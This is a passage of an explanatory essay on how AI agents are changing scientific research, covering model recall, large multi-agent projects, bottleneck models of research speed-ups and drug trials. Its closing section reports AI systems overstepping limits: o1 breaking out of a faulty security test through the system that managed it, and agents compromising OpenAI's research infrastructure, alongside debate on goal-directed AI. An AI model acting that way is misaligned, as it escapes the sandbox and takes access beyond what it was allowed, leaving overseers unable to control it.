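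A broader memory might help more with building theories, which requires fitting many facts together. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026). All had to predict which features of an academic paper go with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to propose a theory to explain the pattern. The correct answers came from a separate analysis of published papers.

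The table shows how well the predictions matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. "Pairs" means predicting which two features matter in combination.

| Task | Average person | Average model | All people combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
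| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

The models' largest individual advantage was in the task with 78 possible pairs, where a person's limited working memory should matter most. But on the same task for gender, both people and models did little better than chance.

When predicting single features, people gained more than models did from having their predictions pooled. On race, pooling raised people's score by 0.173 and the models' by 0.059. People's predictions varied more, so their errors were more likely to cancel out. Specialization may contribute to that variety, since researchers who have read different things make different mistakes. If so, specialization has some value even when no individual knows more than a model does.

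Independent raters who did not know the source gave higher marks to the models' theories, which were more elaborate than people's. But greater complexity was not associated with better predictions, and people's simpler theories predicted more for their size. The models also revised their theories more readily after seeing the results. The predictions were scored against correlations from one area of social science, and Li and colleagues note that a good theory can fail to match those correlations.

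### Gaps and errors in recall

Models recall common facts much more reliably than rare ones. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a large set of trivia questions. One model, BLOOM, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Larger models recall more, but they are still less likely to recall a finding that appears in only one obscure paper. This is a problem for research, because a forgotten result that would solve a problem almost always appears in few documents.

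A model that does not remember a fact may still answer confidently. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that this follows partly from the statistics of training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. They calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Common tests make the problem worse because they give some credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

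A model can also recall a fact in one direction only. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. Given the parents and asked for the celebrity, it was right 33% of the time. This is a problem for finding undiscovered connections, since a link may depend on recalling a fact in the less familiar direction. The problem largely disappears when the fact is in the context window, which is one reason to combine recall with search.

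Models also tend to recall ideas without their sources. Wood complains that the unit distance proof did not properly cite closely related earlier work. When people leave out such work, readers assume they did not know it, but a model has in some sense read it all. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the model's chain of thought probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. A missing citation makes a result harder to check and deprives people of credit.

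### What nobody wrote down

Even perfect recall of the literature would leave out tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Published articles described the design, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from the articles alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Some of the necessary skill was in details that the builders did not know were important.

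In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, Qi (2026) lists what papers usually omit, including failed attempts, practical tricks and the reasons for decisions. Each new student has to work out much of this again. Qi, a physicist, is still optimistic that models can absorb some know-how, because they learn from records of how people reason and solve problems as well as from finished results.

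How far this goes probably depends on how much of a trade is written down. Programmers write down a lot, including records of changes, bug reports and public arguments about fixes, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering well. Researchers seldom write down how they decide that a result is too thin to publish or that an idea deserves another week, and the agents were poor at both decisions. Chemists write down even less about how they can tell when a mixture looks wrong.

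Failed experiments are easier to recover, because people often record them even when they don't publish them. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on nearly 4,000 reactions from old laboratory notebooks, many of them failures. The program then predicted conditions for making new crystals with an 89% success rate, against 78% for experienced chemists relying on their own judgement. A language model could not have recalled what was in those notebooks unless someone had first made them available for training.

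Qi expects agents to collect more of this knowledge once they work inside laboratories, where they can see failed trials and how instruments behave. Researchers might then publish an agent with a paper, so readers could ask it why the team chose one approximation over another. The agent could pass on what it had observed or been told, but not what a technician did by feel and never mentioned.

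## Why AI research systems still divide work among many agents

In Jones's model, teams disappear once one researcher has reached the frontier of every field. Language models come closer to that than any person does, but AI research systems still divide work among many agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That is nearly twice the number of authors on the joint estimate of the Higgs boson's mass. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had found a new enzyme system.

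The way the two companies organized these agents suggests that the agents were doing something other than pooling knowledge. If they were pooling it, teams would still serve that purpose even when each member has broad recall.

### How 10,000 agents found one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. According to the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can stop being smooth. A smooth outside force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks and speeds up, with its speed growing without limit within a finite time.

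All the agents ran on the same internal model. OpenAI describes no specialists among them, only groups with different versions of the question. Agents could send messages within their group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. The work went as follows:

1. OpenAI set groups to work on several unsolved problems. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it.
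2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.
3. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The groups tried different approaches. After a while, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.
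5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started.
6. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a direct message. OpenAI's staff also did some of the coordinating by choosing the problems and deciding when to move agents and share results. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

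According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI began work on its proof after hearing rumours that turned out to concern unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, but it has denied all allegations about the proof's origins. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a stronger result in November, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit even with no outside force.

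### A search through 1.9 billion clusters of proteins

Anthropic's project was more like a very large reading job. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had copies of Claude search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Conventional software sorts such enzymes by features people chose in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to look for. A biologist reading the sequences might notice them, but no biologist has time to read that many.

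Claude noticed an odd system in some very large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for a reverse transcriptase appears alongside a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that modern gene editing is based on, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) gives the scale as 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens over 21.5 hours. The agents searched without human help and wrote reports, which people reviewed. Anthropic's scientists then directed a second phase, in which Claude wrote and ran the code for further analysis. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a University of Copenhagen biologist says the finding matches work that the Copenhagen team had been sharing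 with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts.

### Why one agent is not enough

One reason to divide the work is that context windows are limited in size. The enzyme search used enough tokens to fill a million-token window more than 200 times, but the average session used only about 227,000. An agent can continue past the end of its window by replacing older text with a summary, but Asyncdot, a software company, warns in its guide *Orchestrating Claude Code Agents* (2026) that the summary loses specifics that may matter later. Asyncdot recommends having one session give instructions and check results while others do the work, and keeping a record of the project outside all of them.

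Dividing the work also saves time. In 88 hours, 10,000 agents do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. This comparison probably overstates the saving, because a large group repeats some work and explores dead ends at the same time as the route that succeeds. Some steps must also wait for others. If 1% of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish it more than 100 times faster than one.

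A third reason is that one attempt may fail where another would succeed. Language models generate text partly at random, so copies given the same problem can try different things. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of working, 1,000 independent attempts will include a success 63% of the time, and 10,000 almost always will. Repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can recognize a success. They must also be independent, because running more copies does not help if they all miss the same idea.

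None of these reasons for dividing work is that an agent lacks knowledge. Ted Hoff needed Federico Faggin because Faggin knew how to do something Hoff did not, whereas copies of a model all start with the same knowledge. Copies can still serve some of the five purposes of a team, by adding labor, working in parallel and perhaps checking one another, but they gain nothing by pooling what they learned in training.

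The agents do come to know different things as they work. An agent that has spent ten hours on one step of a proof has details in its context window that the others lack. This is a kind of specialization, but it lasts only as long as the job, and the agent can pass on much of what it found in a message. The constraint is how much an agent can attend to at once, not how long it takes to learn a field, so it most resembles the human limit on working memory.

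### One agent against a group on the same budget

Groups of agents often look better than single agents because they use more tokens. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90% on the company's internal test of research questions. But its multi-agent systems typically used almost four times as many tokens as its single agents. In a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

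In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues, mostly at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of group, keeping the tools and token budgets constant. In the first kind, agents worked separately. In the second they reported to a coordinator, in the third they talked to each other, and in the fourth they reported to a coordinator and also talked to each other. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and organization.

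| Task | Change in performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | about 81% better with a coordinator |
| Research on the web | about 9% better when agents talked to each other |
| Planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the kind of group |

Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can study a company's sales while another studies its costs. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step uses up materials, which changes what the next step can be. A group of agents therefore has to spend much of its budget keeping every agent informed, and human teams also have to spend effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to help little or make results worse once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. This suggests that better models should need groups less often for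 tasks of the same difficulty.

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela made a similar comparison in 2026, using questions whose answers require linking several facts. When single agents and groups had the same number of tokens for thinking, the single agents did as well or better. Tran and Kiela argue that this is to be expected, because a message from one agent to another cannot contain more information about the problem than the sender's full context, and usually contains less. A group therefore has an advantage mainly when it uses more tokens, or when a single agent has trouble using everything in its context window.

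These tasks are far smaller than a proof of the Navier–Stokes result, and a problem that needs 130 billion tokens of work cannot fit in one context window. Comparisons at equal budgets also leave out speed. For someone in a hurry, a group that uses four times the tokens but finishes in a tenth of the time may well be worth the extra money.

### Do expert roles help?

Many AI research systems give their agents roles. Anthropic's Claude Science, for example, has a coordinating agent that creates specialist agents for individual tasks and a reviewer that checks citations and calculations, according to R&D World. These roles resemble those in a human laboratory, although giving a copy of a model the role of chemist does not teach it any chemistry.

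Tests suggest that assigning a model a role does very little by itself. In 2024 Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on four families of models, using 2,410 factual questions, and found that the roles did not improve accuracy overall. In 2025 Savir Basil and colleagues asked newer models difficult questions and told them to be experts in the subject, with much the same result. But telling a model that it knew little tended to make its answers worse.

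Giving agents different jobs is more useful than giving them different titles. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. One copy removed duplicated code, another worked on speed and another wrote documentation. They all had the same skills, but a copy with one job could focus on it. Each copy claimed a task by leaving a note in a shared folder so the others would choose something else.

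Running 16 copies of the agent at once worked well while there were many separate faults to fix. Then the copies tried to compile Linux, a very large program, and all ran into the same fault. Each fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. The extra agents helped again only after a person, Carlini, found a way to split the task. He used an existing compiler for most of Linux and gave each copy a different random part of the rest.

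A team of agents with different knowledge does not always perform well. In 2026, Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found that teams of language models did up to 37.6% worse than their most expert member. Telling the team who the expert was did not solve the problem, because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

### Can copies check one another?

A second copy of a model can catch some mistakes because it did not make them. In 2025 Ken Tsui put identical errors either in a model's own answer or in a message from the user. On average, 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. These models did not reason at length before answering, and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that a fresh copy can be a useful reviewer even if it knows no more than the copy that wrote the answer.

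However, a fresh copy of a model cannot correct a false belief that both copies learned in training. Even different models share many errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of the most accurate models were strongly correlated even across companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

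Shared errors quickly reduce the value of a large group. Suppose that n agents each estimate the same quantity, and that the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ (rho). Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, then 10,000 agents count as 10,000. If ρ is 0.1 they count as about ten, and if it is 0.5 they count as two. These correlations are only illustrations, but they show why a large majority among copies can be weak evidence.

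Letting the copies debate does not seem to add much. In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li compared debate among agents with a simple vote and found that the vote produced most of the improvement usually credited to debate. Agents in a debate can talk each other out of right answers as well as wrong ones.

The most reliable checks do not share the model's errors. Lean checked each step of the Navier–Stokes proof by fixed rules, so OpenAI did not have to trust its agents' opinion of it. Anthropic describes a similar benefit in biology, where a team asked several AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team added a conventional program to do the retrieval. For the many scientific claims that have no such check, a second copy of the model may be the only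 practical reviewer.

### When many researchers rely on the same AI

Copies of a model can also produce too few distinct ideas, even when the model was trained on a vast range of text. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. A year later Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 different models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

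If most researchers took advice from one such model, a whole field might converge too early. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study when this would do harm. Each simulated research team faces N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test a drug on a certain animal, and the value of each decision depends on K of the others. If K is 0, a team can improve its decisions one at a time, but if K is large, a change that helps now may lead the team away from the best combination.

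In each round, a team can do one of three things:

- copy the decisions of its most successful neighbour, if that would be an improvement;
- change one decision within its own specialty and keep the change if it helps;
- ask an AI, which can advise on only some of the decisions.

The results depend heavily on how self-contained the AI's part of the problem is, which is scored as the share of dependencies that fall inside that part. If the value of a decision depends on the decision itself, three others in the same part and one outside it, four of the five dependencies are inside and the score is 0.8. When the score is high, the AI can improve its part without information about what the team has decided on the rest.

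Fazelpour and colleagues found that an AI giving everyone the same advice helped only if the score was high and teams used the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled on similar strategies too soon and did worse in the long run. Having the AI choose at random among several good recommendations helped only with problems that could be divided easily. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped across a much wider range of problems.

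So one widely used model doesn't have to make everyone think alike, if each team tells it enough about its circumstances. That may be hard, because much of what a team knows about its circumstances is tacit. The simulation is also a simplified model of human specialists with an AI adviser, so we can't use it to determine how much variety real laboratories would lose, or how a group of only agents would behave.

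The simulation also reproduced David Lazer and Allan Friedman's earlier finding that teams that copy each other more often improve faster at first but explore less. OpenAI's agents worked in separate groups before sharing their insights, which should have preserved some variety. But OpenAI reported no comparison with agents that shared everything from the start, so nobody knows how much the separation contributed to the proof.

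### Groups of different agents

Giving agents different goals and resources can help keep their research varied. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which people and AI agents from different institutions would negotiate over money, data and laboratory time. They argue that agents need coordination partly to avoid repeating work and to keep research projects diverse. Two copies of one model might then pursue different questions because they worked for different institutions. Nobody has yet tested such a market at scale, and agents might still bid for the same projects if they all judged them promising.

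Another way is to combine different models. In 2025 Hangfan Zhang and colleagues found that debates among copies of one model often did no better than simpler methods using that model, but that debates improved when the agents ran on different models. Yingxuan Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that two agents with different models, instructions or tools could match 16 identical ones.

However, Wenzhe Li and colleagues found in 2025 that combining several answers from the best single model often beat combining answers from several models, because the weaker models lowered the average quality. A mixed group should therefore do best when its members are about equally good but make different mistakes. Such groups may be getting harder to assemble, since Elliot Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models also make the most similar errors.

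## Limits on research that better memory does not remove

Even a perfectly varied group of agents would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Benjamin Jones's older model dealt with how much a person can feasibly learn. Delays like these are central to his newer model, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), of how much faster a field could progress with AI.

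In the new model, research consists of many tasks, from choosing a question to writing up the results. AI's effect depends on the share of these tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks it doesn't perform hold back the others. Broad recall can increase the first two but does not change the third.

### How much faster could a field go?

Jones combines the output of all the tasks into one number, R, using a generalized mean:

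R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and θ (theta) sets how strongly bottlenecks, the slowest steps, limit the whole. If θ is 1, R is the ordinary average, and a huge improvement in one task can make up for no improvement in the others. If θ is −1, R is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of cancer research in which AI does half of the tasks instantly and for free. The harmonic mean of one and infinity is two, so progress only doubles.

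This example keeps the effort on the other tasks fixed. In the full model, a laboratory can move money from one task to another, and a leap in AI multiplies the rate of progress by

[λ^(−b) × s(1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Before the leap, machines do a share γ (gamma) of the tasks and take a share s of the budget. The leap makes machines λ (lambda) times as productive and leaves people with a fraction ρ (rho) of the tasks they used to do. If machines become infinitely productive, the first term vanishes. With θ = −1, the speed-up is then

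1 / (ρ(1 − s))²

Jones usually sets s to 1/3, because about two thirds of research spending goes on people. If AI takes on 80% of people's tasks, ρ is 0.2 and the field can advance at most about 56 times faster. The table gives this limit for other cases.

| Tasks that become instantaneous and free | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of those machines already do | 1.44 |
| All of those machines already do | 2.25 |
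| Those and 25% of people's tasks | 4 |
| Those and 80% of people's tasks | 56 |
| Those and 90% of people's tasks | 225 |

Most of the 56-fold gain depends on being able to move people and money. Suppose a project takes ten years, AI does eight years of the work instantly, and the other two years cannot be shortened. The project then goes only five times faster, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If staff from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones and get them done five times faster, the gain rises to 25-fold. Making the machines' existing tasks free multiplies it by another 2.25, which gives 56. So for a field where AI can do 80% of the work, the limit may be anywhere from fivefold to 56-fold, depending on whether the rest of the work goes faster when more people do it.

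Jones's main evidence that θ is about −1 comes from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ in hundreds of fields from how teams' results depended on their members, and found a median close to −1. But they measured differences between people, and machines might combine with people differently.

Jones also points out that computers do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago, yet the productivity of the whole economy has only tripled. This supports the idea of bottlenecks but is weak evidence of how strong they are. If tasks combined as a geometric mean (θ = 0), which puts no upper limit on the gain in output, an improvement this large would triple productivity if computers did just under 3% of the economy's work.

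These limits also apply to the initial speed-up. If fishing out makes each advance harder than the last, a field that suddenly goes ten times faster will reach the harder problems sooner and slow down again.

### What Jones now says about the burden of knowledge

Jones discusses the burden of knowledge in only a few sentences of the 2025 paper. He writes that AI's capacity to bring together wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage, but the model has no variable for breadth. In the model, finding a creative combination of ideas is one more task that a person or a machine can do.

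In the San Francisco talk, Jones explains why by comparing research to walking down an endless corridor of closed doors. Most open onto broom closets and a few onto palaces. Experts search near the part they know, which is a shrinking share of the whole. Jones quotes Albert Einstein, who complained in 1932 that knowledge had deepened in every science while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". An AI model is trained on text about every part of the corridor, so it can suggest doors that no single expert would have tried.

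But finding a promising idea is often only the start of a project. Jones gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of. When DeepMind published the predictions in 2023, it listed about 380,000 materials as the most promising, and laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of them. Somebody still has to make the others and find out whether they are useful. Jones expects that AI may become very good at coming up with ideas, and that experiments will then be the bottleneck.

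Jones still expects AI to change how people organize research. Designing and making a modern jet engine takes people from about 30 PhD disciplines, and AI could stand in for some of them, so Jones predicts smaller human teams. This is consistent with the newer model, because lifting the burden of knowledge could reduce the need for specialists while the time needed for experiments still held back progress in a field.

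### A trial that takes a year

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue slowly stiffens the lungs. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company asks for approval. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. That took about 18 months, and the company announced the result in early 2021. Testing has taken more than five years since then, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

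Patients in the trial take the drug once a day for 52 weeks, according to *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The trial has to be long because the disease is slow. Doctors follow it by measuring how much air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. In two large trials of an earlier drug, nintedanib, published in 2014, patients on a placebo lost a little over 200 millilitres of this capacity in a year, and patients on the drug lost a little over 100. The difference is about two millilitres a week, while two good readings from the same patient on the same day can differ by up to 150 millilitres. After a week, it would be very hard to distinguish a drug that works from one that doesn't, even with a very large trial. Side effects that take months to appear would also not show up in a short trial.

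Better knowledge could still save a lot of time, mainly by reducing the number of trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model a team that tests one candidate after another until one works. If each candidate has a chance p of working, the team needs 1/p tests on average. An AI system that raises p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 cuts the average from 1,000 tests to ten. A perfect system would cut it to one, but would not make that test any faster.

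Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages, generating questions, ideas and designs and then testing them, and multiply the productivity of the stages together. If AI makes design 100 times as productive, research as a whole also becomes 100 times as productive. If total productivity were instead the harmonic mean of four equal stages, the same improvement would raise it by only a third. The product fits better when AI finds candidates that are more likely to work, because the team then needs fewer tests. The harmonic mean fits better when AI produces equally good candidates faster, because the laboratory still has to test just as many.

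Knowledge could also shorten a trial if researchers found an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicted how patients would fare a year later. But they would first have to follow patients for a year to show that the sign was reliable.

In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a set of slides based on the same work, Oettl (2026) says that clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. Oettl concludes that AI has moved the bottleneck in drug discovery from design to testing. Software is different because programmers can test it on a computer, so AI can try and test thousands of ideas without waiting for physical experiments. If so, AI research should be one of the fields that AI speeds up most.

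### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI has estimated how much of its own research its agents can do without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

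Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A lack of general knowledge probably doesn't explain this gap, since the same models do both jobs and were trained on a great deal of text about programming. Serving code may depend more on details of OpenAI's own systems, and a small mistake in it can make the whole task fail.

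Reliability matters more in a long project than in an exam. Jones points out that 98% is an excellent test score, but that failing on the other 2% can be enough to ruin a project. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, a project with 50 steps that all have to work succeeds only about 36% of the time unless somebody catches the errors.

OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it would be a mistake to use it in Jones's formula as the share of research that AI has taken over. Researchers presumably kept many other tasks because they expected agents to fail at them. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts research into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. Use of agents had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still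 a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

The amount of text is a poor measure of how much planning matters, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while its code can take thousands of lines. But the amount is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people were still making these decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November the company still described humans as central to AI development.

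Experiments also limit AI research, even though they run on computers. Testing whether a new training method works for a large model requires training one, which occupies thousands of expensive chips. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. Jones's model makes the same prediction.

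### Is human judgement a lasting bottleneck?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that judgement will remain a human task for longer than the rest of research. They define judgement as the ability to recognize what matters about a situation, real or imagined, and to weigh conflicting aims. Scientists use it to notice that an odd result is worth explaining, to guess at an explanation when there is little data, and to decide how much risk of side effects a drug's benefits justify.

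Their paper assumes, but does not show, that AI will lack good judgement across the full range of science for about ten years. They give some reasons, such as the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell, but they concede that a model trained on examples might pick up tacit knowledge that no programmer could write down as rules.

The main example Agrawal and colleagues use shows how risky the assumption is. In the ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, guesses the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In early 2024 the best general models solved about 9%. By the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had solved 87.5%. The designers then replaced the puzzles with harder ones, and AI scores fell to a few per cent. By January 2026 the best systems had reached 54%, against 60% for the average person. Agrawal and colleagues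 expected the gap to narrow further but to persist across the wide range of subjects in which people have good judgement.

In the same paper, published in March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues named mathematics and theoretical physics as fields where AI struggled to come up with new explanations. Two months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture using a guess that good mathematicians had considered and dropped. So at least in mathematics, AI can make some of the guesses that Agrawal and colleagues reserved for people.

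The 2026 results provide less evidence about the other uses of judgement. People chose both the unit distance problem and the Navier–Stokes problem, and already knew that the answers would be important. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, which Agrawal and colleagues describe. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested judged their own experiments poorly.

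That kind of poor judgement is a weakness of particular models, and later ones may not have it. But a better model can't be expected to make lungs scar faster. And even if AI could weigh a drug's risks against its benefits well, patients and regulators may want people to make that decision.

### Plans for people and plans for experiments

If a researcher had broad recall and could copy itself, much of the planning in today's science would be unnecessary. A doctoral programme is a plan for turning one person into an expert over several years. A laboratory head plans years ahead because students need time to learn, staff need contracts, and a person who has spent five years on one method cannot easily switch to another.

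Grant proposals are partly this kind of planning. Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and colleagues estimated in 2013 that Australian researchers had spent 550 working years writing the 3,727 proposals for a single round of medical funding, of which only about a fifth succeeded. Proposals commit a group to several years of work largely because people need several years of salary. OpenAI could move agents to the Navier–Stokes problem straight away because it had no one to retrain and no contracts to wait for. But it still had to decide which problem to give computing power to. Grant proposals also help funders choose between projects, and they will be needed for that as long as money is scarce.

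Plans for dividing work also exist partly to suit people. A human team agrees in advance who will do what because handing over half-finished work is slow and loses information. AI agents divide work too, but they can redivide it every few hours.

Even a researcher with a perfect memory would have to plan the order of experiments, because experiments take time and money and nobody knows how they will turn out. Suppose that a drug has to pass a one-week safety test and a one-year trial, and that half of all candidates fail the safety test. If the safety test comes first, a candidate takes 27 weeks on average, one week for every candidate plus 52 weeks for the half that pass. If the trial comes first, every candidate takes at least 52 weeks. Broad recall helps only where somebody has already done the experiment and published the result.

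Ross King and colleagues measured the value of such plans in 2004 with a robot that studied what certain yeast genes do. The robot formed hypotheses, chose and ran an experiment, and used the result to rule hypotheses out. When it weighed each experiment's cost against what the experiment was expected to reveal, it reached the same accuracy for about a third of the cost of always picking the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth of the cost of picking at random. It did about as well as people given the same task.

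### Does planning experiments require long-range goals?

AI systems will also have to order experiments, so some researchers have asked what kind of system can do it. The answer matters for safety because a system that pursues a distant goal may resist people who try to stop or redirect it.

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could automate research, including research on AI, as a collection of services. One system would propose designs, another would test them and a third would look for faults, each with a limited task, budget and amount of time. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler applied the same idea to planning. Some systems would draft competing plans, others would criticize them, and people would choose a plan and assign its steps. The arrangement could work towards a result many years away without any one system having that result as its goal.

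In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would not act in the world. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Researchers could ask it which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, then decide for themselves whether to run that experiment.

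In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome, and they say hard problems require both. Research plans rarely work as first written. Equipment breaks, results make no sense, and the researcher has to keep finding new routes to the same end. In a 2023 essay, Soares argued that anything able to do this over a long task "wants" the result in a behavioural sense, whatever happens inside it. He and Yudkowsky therefore expect that training AI to succeed at hard research will also train it to pursue outcomes, including some that nobody intended.

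Both sides accept that somebody or something has to direct research, but they disagree about whether people can keep doing so while AI systems do everything else.

King's robot is evidence for Drexler and Bengio's view, because a program with no goal beyond choosing the next experiment planned about as well as people did. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has also helped biologists a great deal without planning anything. But King's robot chose its yeast experiments from a short list that people had drawn up, and its hypotheses were all of one type. No such list exists for a disease with no known cause. In the Navier–Stokes project, people did some of the steering, but only at the highest level, and the agents found their own way through the mathematics for days at a time.

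The best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view is how much persistence seems to matter. It helped OpenAI's model solve the unit distance problem, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed partly for lack of it. Persistence can also lead a system past limits that people meant it to respect. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into a server and find a secret, but a fault in the test had kept the server from starting. The model found a way into the system that managed the test, started a new copy of the server and had it print the secret. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to train them.

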